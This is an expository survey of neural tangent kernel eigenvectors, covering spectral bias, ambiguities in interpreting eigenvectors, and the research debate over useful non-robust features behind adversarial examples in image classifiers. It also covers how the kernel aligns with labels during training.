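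For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in three or more dimensions, the sines and cosines are replaced by spherical harmonics, the natural waves on a sphere, whose degree corresponds to frequency. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) notes that they are eigenvectors of every kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs. *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) proves that, for a two-layer ReLU network without constant terms, the eigenvalues are zero for odd degrees from 3 upwards, as in the table. The other eigenvalues shrink like 1/kᵖ, where k is the degree and p is the number of input dimensions. At high degrees, doubling the degree therefore divides the eigenvalue by about 8 in three dimensions and about 1,000 in ten. Adding constant terms to the neurons removes the zeros.

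These eigenvalues help explain spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn low-frequency functions first. Frequency here means how quickly the output changes as the input changes, not the amount of fine detail within an image. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) described the bias as a preference for functions that vary globally without local fluctuations, and found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a more complicated surface.

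Cao, Fang and colleagues connected this behaviour to the NTK in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019). They proved that training splits along the kernel's eigenfunctions, the counterparts of eigenvectors for a continuous distribution of inputs, and that each eigenvalue sets how fast the network learns along its eigenfunction. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, wide networks learn low-degree harmonics more easily than high-degree ones. The strength of this bias depends on the activation function. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the extra training time for high frequencies grows polynomially with frequency for ReLU but exponentially for infinitely smooth activations, which makes high frequencies prohibitively slow to learn in the kernel regime.

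Large eigenvalues do not always correspond to low frequencies, however. In the six-point example, the wave with one cycle has a larger eigenvalue than the constant. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that the bias is towards the main patterns of variation in the dataset, whatever their frequency. Its analysis covers very deep networks that stay close to linear in their weights. When the correlations between inputs oscillate at some frequency, such a network learns components near that frequency before lower ones. *Spectral methods* (2026), an overview, also treats the NTK explanation of spectral bias as valid only in certain situations.

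Symmetry also affects what an experiment can show. Lin observes that the NTK reflects the structure of both the data and the architecture before training starts, and uses this to explain why Fourier waves appear in the kernel of an untrained network for modular addition. If a trained network's leading eigenvectors are Fourier waves, training may not have produced them. Comparing them with the eigenvectors at initialisation helps to show whether it did.

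### Why a group of eigenvectors can mean more than one

Kernel features depend on the dataset as well as the trained function. Suppose the training set in the two-point example contains x₁ twice, with label 1 for both copies and −1 for x₂. The fully trained function is the same as before, because the extra copy adds no new requirement. But the top eigenvector is now about (1, 1, 0.56) instead of (1, 1), and its label projection is no longer zero. It contributes 0.62 to the output on x₁, and the next eigenvector contributes 0.38. Two researchers could therefore analyse the same function with slightly different datasets and disagree about whether the top eigenvector matters.

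A large random sample reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) reports that the normalised top eigenvalue of a trained network's kernel was roughly stable by about 5,000 inputs. This was only one eigenvalue of one model, and smaller eigenvalues may need more data. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues seem more stable than the rest. *Data-Efficient Augmentation for Training Neural Networks* (2022) found that altering the training images changed them less, both in a small network on MNIST and in a residual network on CIFAR-10.

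Eigenvectors must also be orthogonal (the inner product of any two is zero), whereas the properties people care about often overlap. Suppose a kernel counts how many of two properties a pair of animals share: having wings and laying eggs.

| | Robin | Bat | Snake | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has wings | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lays eggs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Eigenvector with eigenvalue 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
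| Eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The first eigenvector is the sum of the "has wings" and "lays eggs" rows, and the second is the wings row minus the eggs row. Neither eigenvector matches either property, although the kernel is built from only these two properties. Adding the eigenvectors gives twice the wings row, and subtracting the second from the first gives twice the eggs row. Comparing each eigenvector with each property would not reveal that the two pairs span the same subspace, meaning that they have the same set of weighted sums.

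Equal eigenvalues create a further ambiguity. On the six-point circle, the sine and cosine with one full wave share the eigenvalue 3/4, so every weighted sum of them is also an eigenvector with that eigenvalue. The wave can therefore start anywhere on the circle, and software picks the starting point arbitrarily. This choice does not affect the sum of the kernel features over the block of eigenvectors that share the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are only nearly equal, the eigenvectors are unique, but a small change in the kernel, such as one from a different random initialisation, can rotate them a long way within the space they span.

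Researchers can compare whole blocks of eigenvectors with a feature, or rotate the eigenvectors within a block before interpreting them. *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* uses the symmetries of the dataset to choose the rotation. But rotation makes a match easier to find. If a block has 100 eigenvectors and the dataset has 1,000 inputs, a random pattern has on average 10% of its squared length inside the block. A good test compares the match with this baseline, and ideally fixes the rotation by a rule that does not depend on the feature the researcher hopes to find.

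### Networks with several outputs

For a network with C outputs, the kernel value for a pair of inputs is a C × C table. Each entry is the inner product of two gradients, one for an output on the first input and one for an output on the second. A researcher has to turn these tables into a single matrix before computing eigenvectors.

| Kernel | How to build it | Entries in each eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
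| Per-class | Use the gradients of one chosen output | N |
| Trace | Add the same-output products over all outputs | N |
| Sum of logits | Add the outputs together, then take one gradient | N |
| Flattened | Keep every pair of outputs | N × C |

The logits are the class scores the network computes before converting them into probabilities. A per-class eigenvector describes patterns in one logit, and other logits can have different eigenvectors. A trace eigenvector applies to the whole network. A flattened eigenvector has a separate entry for each combination of input and logit, so it can represent a pattern that raises one logit on some pictures and a different logit on others.

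At infinite width, the choice makes little difference. Jacot and colleagues proved that each table then becomes a single number times the identity matrix, so the gradients of different outputs are orthogonal and all outputs share the same eigenvectors. The kernel-feature formula still applies, with C label projections for each eigenvector.

Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022) proved in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* that in finite networks at initialisation, the products between different outputs shrink relative to the rest as 1/√width. But when they measured the kernels of four architectures on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found that these products were far from negligible in most practical networks.

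A reduced kernel can then miss a similarity between two pictures. Suppose a network has two weights and two outputs, A and B. On the first picture, the gradients of A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and on the second they are swapped. The trace kernel is zero because each output's gradient on the first picture is orthogonal to its gradient on the second. Yet a step that raises A on the first picture also raises B on the second. The flattened kernel includes this link, while the sum-of-logits kernel shows that the pictures are related but not which outputs are involved.

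Researchers still use the smaller kernels because the flattened one is so large. According to Mohamadi and colleagues, it takes more than 1.8 terabytes of memory for the CIFAR-10 training set, while a kernel with one number per pair of images takes about 20 gigabytes. Engel and colleagues, who studied the trace kernel as a surrogate for trained networks, divide it by the lengths of the gradients so that every input has a similarity of 1 with itself. This prevents inputs with very large gradients from dominating, but it also changes the eigenvectors. Results from different kernels are therefore not directly comparable.

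*How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) shows that, for a two-layer linear network under certain assumptions, each flattened eigenvector is a pattern over the data multiplied by a fixed direction in output space. Nonlinear networks need not have this structure.

### The matching direction in weight space

Every eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue also has a partner among the weights. For a network with one output, let J be the matrix whose rows are the output gradients on the N training inputs, with one column for each weight. The Gram matrix is JJᵀ. The singular value decomposition writes J as

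J = Σᵢ σᵢ vᵢ uᵢᵀ

Here vᵢ is the eigenvector with one entry per input, uᵢ is a unit vector with one entry per weight, and σᵢ is a positive number whose square is λᵢ. The partner of vᵢ is uᵢ = Jᵀvᵢ/σᵢ, a sum of the training inputs' gradients weighted by the entries of vᵢ. *REMIND* (2026), a paper on medical data, computes such a sum for the top eigenvector to find the combination of examples that dominates the updates during training.

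If the weights move a small distance ε along uᵢ, the outputs on the training inputs change by about εσᵢvᵢ. On a new input x, the output changes by about εσᵢ times the extended eigenvector, λᵢ⁻¹ Θ(x, X) vᵢ. The extended eigenvector therefore measures how much the output on x changes when the weights move along uᵢ.

The network f(x) = abx is an example with two weights. At a = 1 and b = 2, its gradient is (2x, x). For training inputs 1 and 2, the rows of J are (2, 1) and (4, 2), so v is proportional to (1, 2), u is proportional to (2, 1), and σ is 5. Adding 0.02 to a and 0.01 to b raises the outputs on the two inputs by about 0.05 and 0.10, in proportion to v. Adding 0.01 to a and subtracting 0.02 from b, a change perpendicular to u, leaves both outputs almost unchanged because the product ab stays close to 2.

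The pairing also explains why the weights must move farther to fit labels along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. A linearised network that starts with zero output fits the labels by moving its weights a distance of |vᵢᵀy|/σᵢ along each uᵢ. If the labels project equally onto two eigenvectors, the weights must move 10 times as far for the one whose eigenvalue is 100 times smaller.

Because uᵢ is a direction in weight space, an experimenter can move the weights along it and test how the network's behaviour changes. The predicted effect is accurate only for small movements, because larger ones change the gradients and therefore both vᵢ and uᵢ. Moving the weights along uᵢ can also change the output on inputs outside the dataset, including inputs unrelated to the property that the eigenvector seems to track.

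## Useful features that look like noise in image kernels

Before anyone looked for useful, noise-like features in a kernel, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that image classifiers rely on faint predictive patterns that people cannot see, and that adversarial perturbations reverse these patterns. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so a faint texture that usually appears with cats is as useful for recognizing them as ears or a tail.

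They define a feature as any function of the input, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, coded as +1 or −1. It is robust if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. A useful feature that loses this correlation under attack is called useful and non-robust.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

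To test the claim, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the faint patterns match the labels. They perturbed each training image slightly until a standard classifier put it in another class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the images look mislabelled, because a dog labelled "cat" still looks like a dog. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

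In one version they picked each new class at random, so the visible content did not predict the label. In the other, the new class depended on the original class, so all dogs, for example, got the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible content of this second set would do worse than chance on the real test.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
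|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance on CIFAR-10 is 10%, so the perturbations must have carried information that also holds for ordinary photographs.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter the training images. For each one, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the training image in the network's last hidden layer. The new image should keep mainly what the robust network responds to. A network trained normally on these new images had good accuracy and some resistance to attack. When they used a standard network as the filter, accuracy was still good but the resistance almost vanished. They concluded that vulnerability comes partly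 from the data and not only from the training method.

### Objections and later tests

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of a set of responses published in *Distill*, Goh (2019) pointed out that a small perturbation can also slightly change a robust feature. If every image relabelled "plane" becomes slightly bluer, a network trained on random labels can learn to associate planes with blue, which is a visible cue. To measure this leakage, Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 23.5% when trained on the random-label set, but only 6.8% when trained on the shifted-label set. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which matches the ImageNet result in the table. The CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%, so leakage may explain a larger share than the comparison suggests. Leakage does not explain the shifted-label result, which is therefore the better evidence despite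 its lower accuracy.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fool one network but not ten others trained on the same data. These perturbations fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary ones. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with them, the new network scored 2.5% on the real test set. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do.

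Nakkiran also called the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that differs from it only on images that never occur naturally. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features, and only the experiments can show that they matter.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned what "useful" should mean. They trained networks on the filtered images by four methods, three of which use no labels, and fitted a linear classifier to the activations. On CIFAR-10, images with robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy that the original images gave with every method. With non-robust features, the worst method kept 31%. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts that suit one kind of training. Their results limit how much we can learn about images in general from these features,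 but hardly affect the claim about ordinary classifiers, which train on labels.

Recent work mostly supports the mislabelling result but undermines the companion experiment. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Networks trained on the perturbed images reached 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. But networks trained on the filtered "robust" images kept only 2.0% accuracy under attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), while adversarially trained networks kept 61.6%. The filtered images did help against attacks of up to 3/255, where accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for a standard network. Crawford and colleagues found signs that the network trained on filtered images had learned non-robust features again, perhaps because robust features are partly made of them.

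They also estimated how often an attack exploits features that other networks share. For each successful attack on a standard network, they checked whether it changed the average output of four other networks trained in the same way. At a perturbation size of 3/255, about 40% of the attacks barely changed this average, which suggests that they exploited quirks of one network. At 8/255, the share was only 0.2%. Both sides of the 2019 debate were therefore right about some attacks, and perturbation size largely determines which kind an attacker finds.

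Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-label version on five sets of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. Accuracy was well above chance on all five, for example 59% on tissue slides, where chance was 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays, where chance was 50%. Because the labels were random, Goh's leakage could account for part of this accuracy. When the researchers blurred the images or added noise, standard networks lost much more accuracy than adversarially trained ones on four of the five sets.

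Non-robust patterns can also mislead a classifier on unaltered photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The standard network alone was right on 10.0% of them, and the robust network alone on 4.3%. After the researchers removed fine detail from the photographs that only the robust network got right, the standard network classified 31.8% of them correctly. Some of these were probably borderline cases, where almost any alteration could have changed the answer. In a more informative test, the researchers moved the fine detail onto a different photograph. The same wrong answer appeared in only 0.17% of cases, so the effect of a pattern depends on the image around it.

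### Scoring the features of a fixed kernel

None of these experiments isolates a single non-robust feature. The eigenvectors of an infinite-width NTK split its prediction into separate terms, called kernel features. Tsilivis and Kempe isolate non-robust features by scoring each of these terms as a classifier.

A feature's usefulness is its accuracy on held-out images, where the predicted class is given by the feature's sign if there are two classes and by the largest of its ten outputs if there are ten. Its robustness is its accuracy after a worst-case perturbation of each image. Tsilivis and Kempe call a feature useful if it is more accurate than always guessing the most common label, which means an accuracy above 0.5 for two balanced classes or 0.1 for ten. A useful feature is non-robust if its robustness is zero or very close to it.

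These scores replace the correlations in the 2019 definitions, and the two measures can give different results. Suppose a feature equals the label on 90% of images and −10 times the label on the other 10%. Its accuracy is 90%, but its average product with the label is 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, so it is not useful by the 2019 definition. Kernel regression adds up the features' values, not just their signs, so such a feature could harm the full prediction despite its accuracy.

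The experiments used two tasks, classifying the ten digits of MNIST and telling cars from planes in CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 task had 5,000 training images of each class. For MNIST, the main text gives 50,000 training images, but the appendix gives 10,000. Tsilivis and Kempe computed seven kernels from known formulas, five for fully connected networks of increasing depth and two for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. They did not train any networks for this part of the study.

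To measure robustness, they attacked each feature separately with the fast gradient sign method. This computes the gradient with respect to the pixels and changes every pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

x̃ = x − yε · sign(∇f(x))

Here f is the feature, y is the label (+1 or −1), and ε was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The method takes only one step and can miss the worst perturbation, so a feature that survives it might still fail under a more thorough attack. Any feature that fails under this method is certainly non-robust.

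For a given photograph, the same gradient measures how strongly a small change to each pixel would change the feature's value. Displaying these values as an image gives a picture of the feature. For two classes, the gradient of the whole model's loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the features' losses, so an adversarial perturbation splits into parts that each belong to one kernel feature.

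### Readable features first, noise later

Tsilivis and Kempe plotted the usefulness and robustness of the first 100 features, in order of eigenvalue. The features with the largest eigenvalues were mostly robust, on both datasets and for all the kernels. Some also had gradients that a person could interpret. For a photograph of a car, the fourth feature seemed to respond to the dominant colour and the fifth to horizontal edges. The plots also contained many features that predicted the label but stopped predicting it under the attack, and their gradients looked random.

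The top five gradients were fairly similar for all seven kernels, which suggests that the data determine the leading features more than the architecture does. But all seven kernels come from small, plain architectures at infinite width, so the similarity may not extend to the much deeper networks in common use.

A linear feature shows why a large eigenvalue tends to go with robustness. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. One simple linear feature is a weighted sum of these numbers in which every weight is +0.018 or −0.018, so the weight vector has length 1. An attack with ε = 8/255 can change each number by up to 0.031, so it can shift the sum by 0.031 × 0.018 × 3,072, or about 1.7, whatever the pattern of signs. If all the weights are positive, the sum measures brightness, which varies a lot between photographs, say with a standard deviation of 6. If the signs alternate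 from pixel to pixel, neighbouring values nearly cancel and the standard deviation might be 0.3. The attack can therefore move the brightness feature by about 0.3 standard deviations and the fine-grained one by almost 6. Kernels generally give large eigenvalues to patterns that vary strongly across the data, which a small perturbation cannot easily reverse.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived the general form of this calculation and applied it to trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10. The features were the main linear patterns of variation in the pixels. Finer patterns were less robust but also less useful, and no single pattern was clearly both useful and non-robust. Goh had to combine several patterns to construct such features. Tsilivis and Kempe found many without this step, perhaps because kernel features are nonlinear, and perhaps also because their threshold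 for "useful" is low.

A wide network learns the terms with large eigenvalues first, so it should learn robust features early and non-robust ones later. Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that this explains why accuracy rises during ordinary training while robustness falls. It also fits their observation that the loss gradient for a given photograph starts out coherent and becomes noisier during training.

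### How far above chance?

A score just above 0.5 is weak evidence that a feature predicts anything. A feature unrelated to the labels would score above 0.5 on held-out images about half the time, so about 50 of 100 such features would count as "useful". Tsilivis and Kempe report no significance test for individual features.

The size of the problem depends on the number of test images. CIFAR-10 has 2,000 test images of cars and planes. If Tsilivis and Kempe used all of them, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 1.1 percentage points, and the best of 100 worthless features would typically score about 53%. Keeping the chance of any false positive among 100 features below 5% would require a threshold of about 54%. For MNIST, with 10,000 test images, the threshold would be about 11%. The digit 1 makes up 11.35% of the standard MNIST test set, so a feature that always predicted "1" would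 pass a threshold of 10%, although Tsilivis and Kempe describe their data as balanced.

A stricter threshold would probably shorten the list of useful, non-robust features but not empty it, because the plots show many of them and not just a cluster at the boundary. It would remove the marginal cases, which are likely to be most common among the later, noisier features.

Weak features can matter together. If 100 features were each right 55% of the time and made their errors independently, a majority vote would be right about 84% of the time. So even if no single late feature clearly beat chance, the late features as a group could account for much of the kernel's accuracy. One could test this by removing whole blocks of features and measuring how much the accuracy falls.

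### What a noisy gradient shows

A feature may be meaningful to people even if its gradient looks like noise. The gradient describes how the feature responds to small changes in one photograph, which is different from what the feature tracks across thousands of photographs.

A feature can be accurate because of one part and look like noise because of another. Goh showed that adding a useless, non-robust pattern to a useful, robust one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. For example, a detector of blue sky might also respond slightly to pixel-level static. The sky makes the detector predictive, but the static is much easier for an attacker to exploit and can dominate the gradient. The shifted-label experiment rules this out as the whole explanation for trained networks. If it were, the attack would reverse only the static, and a new network would learn to associate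 the sky with the wrong class. A kernel feature's usefulness and robustness scores do not distinguish this kind of mixture from a feature whose non-robust pattern is itself predictive.

A feature with a noisy gradient may have a short mathematical description. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) studied kernels that stay the same when all the inputs are rotated together, which include the infinite-width NTKs of fully connected networks. On several real image datasets, the kernels' eigenfunctions were close to simple polynomials (Hermite polynomials) in the principal components, the main linear patterns of variation in the pixels.

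One eigenfunction might be roughly z₃ × z₄₀, where z₃ and z₄₀ measure how much of the 3rd and 40th patterns an image contains, each in units of its own standard deviation. Its gradient is a mix of the two pixel patterns. If the 40th pattern varies ten times less across the data than the 3rd, it has ten times the weight in the gradient when z₃ and z₄₀ are equal, so a picture of the gradient would show mostly fine ripples. The picture would also change from one photograph to the next, even though the formula stays the same. Such a formula is not noise, though it is not a concept like "wheel" either. The approximation does not cover convolutional kernels, which treat neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones.

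A sum of many meaningful features can also look like noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that networks store more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap. An attacker can then shift one feature with a perturbation that slightly activates many unrelated ones and therefore looks random. In small artificial networks, they found that more overlap made attacks more effective and that adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could measure overlap only indirectly and could not vary it. Their account concerns trained networks, but later kernel eigenvectors could be similar mixtures, because closely spaced eigenvalues leave the individual eigenvectors poorly determined.

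*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that people may miss useful features because they have limited visual acuity or can't grasp fine patterns spread over a whole image.

The readable gradients need the same caution. The fourth feature "seems" to show the dominant colour, but that is a judgement from looking at pictures. One could check it by comparing the feature's values with the average colour of each photograph in the dataset. Noisy features could be checked the same way, given a guess about what they track.

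### Attacks from the kernel on wide networks

Tsilivis and Kempe also tested whether the kernel describes actual networks. They trained two-layer ReLU networks of width 1,000 and 10,000 on the same two tasks, with the squared loss and a small learning rate to keep training lazy. They then computed adversarial perturbations using only the infinite-width kernel and the labelled training data, not the networks' weights.

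These perturbations fooled the networks about as well as perturbations computed from the networks themselves, and by the end of training both reduced accuracy to zero. The loss gradients of the network and the kernel also pointed in nearly the same direction throughout training. This agreement is more informative than the success of the attacks, because attacks often transfer between networks. Nakkiran's ordinary perturbations, which were computed without a kernel, fooled a second, independently trained network about half the time.

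In theory, the output of these lazy networks is close to a sum of kernel features, and the experiment confirms that this sum responds to pixel changes as predicted. This result is good evidence that the networks rely on the kernel's features as a whole, including the non-robust ones, since a perturbation that reversed only robust features would have to be larger. The experiment does not identify which features the attack reversed, because the perturbation acts on all of them at once.

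The same reasoning fails for a network whose kernel changes during training. Its output need not be a sum of the initial kernel's features, so an attack based on that kernel could succeed simply because both models respond to similar patterns in the data.

### Keeping only the robust features

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them should give a robust classifier. Tsilivis and Kempe ranked each kernel's features by robustness and built a series of kernel machines from these features, adding the most robust first. They measured each machine's accuracy on ordinary images, on images perturbed to fool that machine, and on images perturbed to fool the full kernel.

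Keeping a limited number of features gave some robustness in classifying cars against planes, but adding more beyond the best number reduced it. For the ten digits, no selection of features gave reasonable accuracy without losing the robustness. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the robust features of a standard model are probably not enough for robust classification.

The failure doesn't show that non-robust features are harmless. A feature counts as robust if its accuracy under attack is clearly above zero, so it can pass while being wrong on most perturbed images. The ranking also comes from attacking each feature separately. The sum of several features is a new function with its own gradient, and an attacker can combine small shifts in many features into a large shift in their sum.

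The contrast between the tasks is not only a matter of two classes against ten. With ten classes the attacker has nine wrong answers to aim for, but the perturbations on MNIST were also almost ten times as large, at 0.3 against 8/255. Digits are mostly black and white and can tolerate larger changes than photographs, so the two limits are hard to compare. Running both tasks at several values of ε would help separate these effects.

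Selection can also only choose among the features that the fixed kernel already has, whereas adversarial training can change the kernel itself in a finite network.

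## How the kernel changes when a finite network is trained

Ordinary training also changes a finite network's kernel, so computing its eigenvectors requires choosing a point in training. The initial kernel does not depend on the labels, so its eigenvectors are the same whether the network will be trained to separate cats from dogs or indoor photographs from outdoor ones.

These eigenvectors also describe the trained network if the kernel stays constant during training. If the kernel changes, each training step acts through a slightly different one. In *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) write the trained network's output as an integral over all of training, which depends on the kernel at every moment. We may therefore learn little about that output from eigenvectors computed at initialisation.

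### Measuring the change

Kernel distance compares the Gram matrices K and K′ of the same inputs at two moments. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, define it as

distance = 1 − Tr(KK′) / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

Tr(KK′) is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The kernel distance is 0 if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, so overall growth doesn't affect it. For example, when both weights of f(x) = abx moved from 1 to 2, the kernel quadrupled but the distance was 0.

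Kernel-label alignment measures how much of the kernel lies along the labels y. Atanasov and colleagues use the formula

alignment = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ |y|²)

If y is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the alignment is λ divided by the square root of the sum of all squared eigenvalues. It equals 1 if all the other eigenvalues are zero. In *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, Baratin, George and colleagues (2020) first centre the kernel by subtracting the average gradient from every gradient, which removes whatever all the inputs have in common.

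Suppose that, of the four pictures of cats and dogs from the first section, Cat 1 and Dog 1 are indoors and the other two are outdoors. The labels for learning this distinction are (1, −1, 1, −1), which is an eigenvector of the kernel with eigenvalue 0.2. Suppose also that training raises this eigenvalue to 3 and leaves the others unchanged.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue of the constant pattern | 2.2 | 2.2 |
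| Eigenvalue of cats against dogs | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Eigenvalue of indoors against outdoors | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Alignment with the indoor–outdoor labels | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Centred alignment with the same labels | 0.14 | 0.90 |

The kernel distance between the two moments is 0.29. Centring can change alignment a great deal. If the labels were cats against dogs, the untrained kernel's alignment would be 0.53 without centring and 0.98 with it. Alignments from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

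Both measures depend mostly on the largest eigenvalues. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, which include many of the noise-like features that Tsilivis and Kempe found, could rotate completely without changing either measure much.

### A fast change, then a slow one

Fort and colleagues tracked the kernel of a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They computed the kernel distance between points in training 0.4 epochs apart, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The kernel changed rapidly for two or three epochs and then kept changing at a slow, roughly constant speed. It also slowed down this way when they held the learning rate constant, so the usual reductions in learning rate don't explain the slowdown.

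They also tested when the kernel became useful. They trained the network normally up to some epoch, then replaced it with its linearised version and continued training with the kernel frozen. Freezing after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error that freezing at the start did. Freezing after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs gave about the same error as full training.

This comparison favours the frozen kernel, because the linearised model starts from what the network has already learned, and Fort and colleagues stopped each run when its test error was lowest. The comparison shows that later kernel changes add little accuracy, but it does not test whether kernel regression from scratch would reproduce the network.

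The infinite-width theory assumes small learning steps as well as a very wide network, so large steps might have caused the theory's failure early in training. To check this, Fort and colleagues compared the linearised model with the full network trained from the same point at a very low learning rate. The full network still did better during the first few epochs, so large steps cannot be the whole explanation.

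In another experiment, copies of a partly trained network were trained on the same data in different random orders. Their kernels ended up farther apart when the network was copied in the first few epochs than when it was copied later. The final kernel, and probably its eigenvectors, can therefore depend on randomness early in training as well as on the data and the architecture.

### How the labels enter the kernel

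Baratin and colleagues showed that the kernel moves towards the labels early in training. In a small example, they trained a six-layer network to decide whether points in a square lay inside a central disc. After 2,000 steps, some of the kernel's top eigenfunctions had taken on the shape of the disc's boundary.

They then trained VGG19, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and computed the flattened kernel for 100 images and ten classes, which has 1,000 eigenvalues. By the time the network fitted its training set, the average eigenvalue had grown more than a hundredfold. The large eigenvalues grew fastest, and the top 40 came to account for more than 70% of the sum of all the eigenvalues. The effective rank, which would be 1,000 if all the eigenvalues were equal and 1 if only one were positive, fell to less than 10% of its initial value.

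The centred alignment with the labels also rose, exceeding 0.5 for some of the layerwise kernels, each of which uses the gradients for a single layer's weights. Lou, Mingard and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, found that most of the rise came in the first few epochs and that alignment usually peaked in a middle layer. They explain the peak by writing each layerwise kernel as the product of two factors, one from the layers before it and one from the layers after it. Each factor loses information about the inputs as it passes through more layers, so a layer in between best balances the two losses.

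Baratin and colleagues gave many training images random labels and left the test labels correct. While test accuracy was rising, the kernel aligned much better with the correct test labels than with the partly random training labels. The kernel therefore reflected the real classes before the network memorised the errors, which suggests that alignment is not just a by-product of fitting the training labels.

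Atanasov and colleagues found that the kernel can align with the labels before the network has learned to predict anything, and they call this silent alignment. In a two-layer ReLU network they trained on 1,000 MNIST images of zeros and ones, the kernel aligned at about time 50, but the loss and the kernel's overall size began to change only at about time 300.

A two-layer linear network, f(x) = a · Wx, shows how this can happen. Its kernel is

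K(x, x′) = (Wx) · (Wx′) + |a|² x · x′

If the initial weights are small, both the output and the kernel start close to zero. The weights grow exponentially along β, the direction that predicts the labels, so the kernel aligns with β while the output is still tiny. Alignment takes a time of about 1/s, where s is the strength of the labels, whereas the loss falls at about (1/s) log(s/σ²), where σ sets the size of the initial weights. With s = 1 and σ = 0.01, these times are about 1 and 9. After alignment, the kernel only grows in scale, so the trained network is equivalent to kernel regression with its final kernel.

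Even perfect feature learning can leave the alignment low. For a linear network with L layers, the final kernel is proportional to x · x′ + (L − 1)(β · x)(β · x′), so the eigenvalue along β is only L times as large as the others. With 100 input dimensions, the alignment rises from 0.10 to about 0.20 with two layers, or to 0.45 with five.

These results rely on small initial weights and on whitened data, which has been transformed to vary equally in every direction. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the kernel was still changing direction while the loss fell, and the final kernel matched the network less well. Silent alignment can therefore occur during training, but it is probably not typical.

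### The leading eigenvectors before and after training

Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*, trained a 16-layer convolutional network to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, and compared the kernel's first ten eigenvectors before and after training. Before training, each eigenvector carried almost no information about the label. Afterwards, most of the label pattern lay along the first eigenvector and a sizeable part along the second. The digits, plotted by their values on the first two eigenvectors, formed a shapeless cloud with the untrained kernel and separate clouds for odd and even with the trained one.

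They explain the change with a simpler model, in which the inputs are random points in d dimensions and the label depends only on the first coordinate. The initial kernel of a fully connected network treats all directions alike. During training, the weights on the first coordinate outgrow the others by a factor proportional to √p, where p is the number of training examples. This has the same effect as shrinking the other coordinates, and the kernel's leading eigenvectors come to depend mainly on the first.

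The contrast arises partly because eigenvectors are considered one at a time. In the simple model, the first coordinate is a weighted sum of d eigenfunctions with equal eigenvalues. These can be rotated arbitrarily among themselves, so each may look uninformative on its own. But rotation can't explain the whole contrast, because it doesn't change the predictions of kernel regression, and Paccolat and colleagues found that regression was much more accurate with the final kernel than with the initial one.

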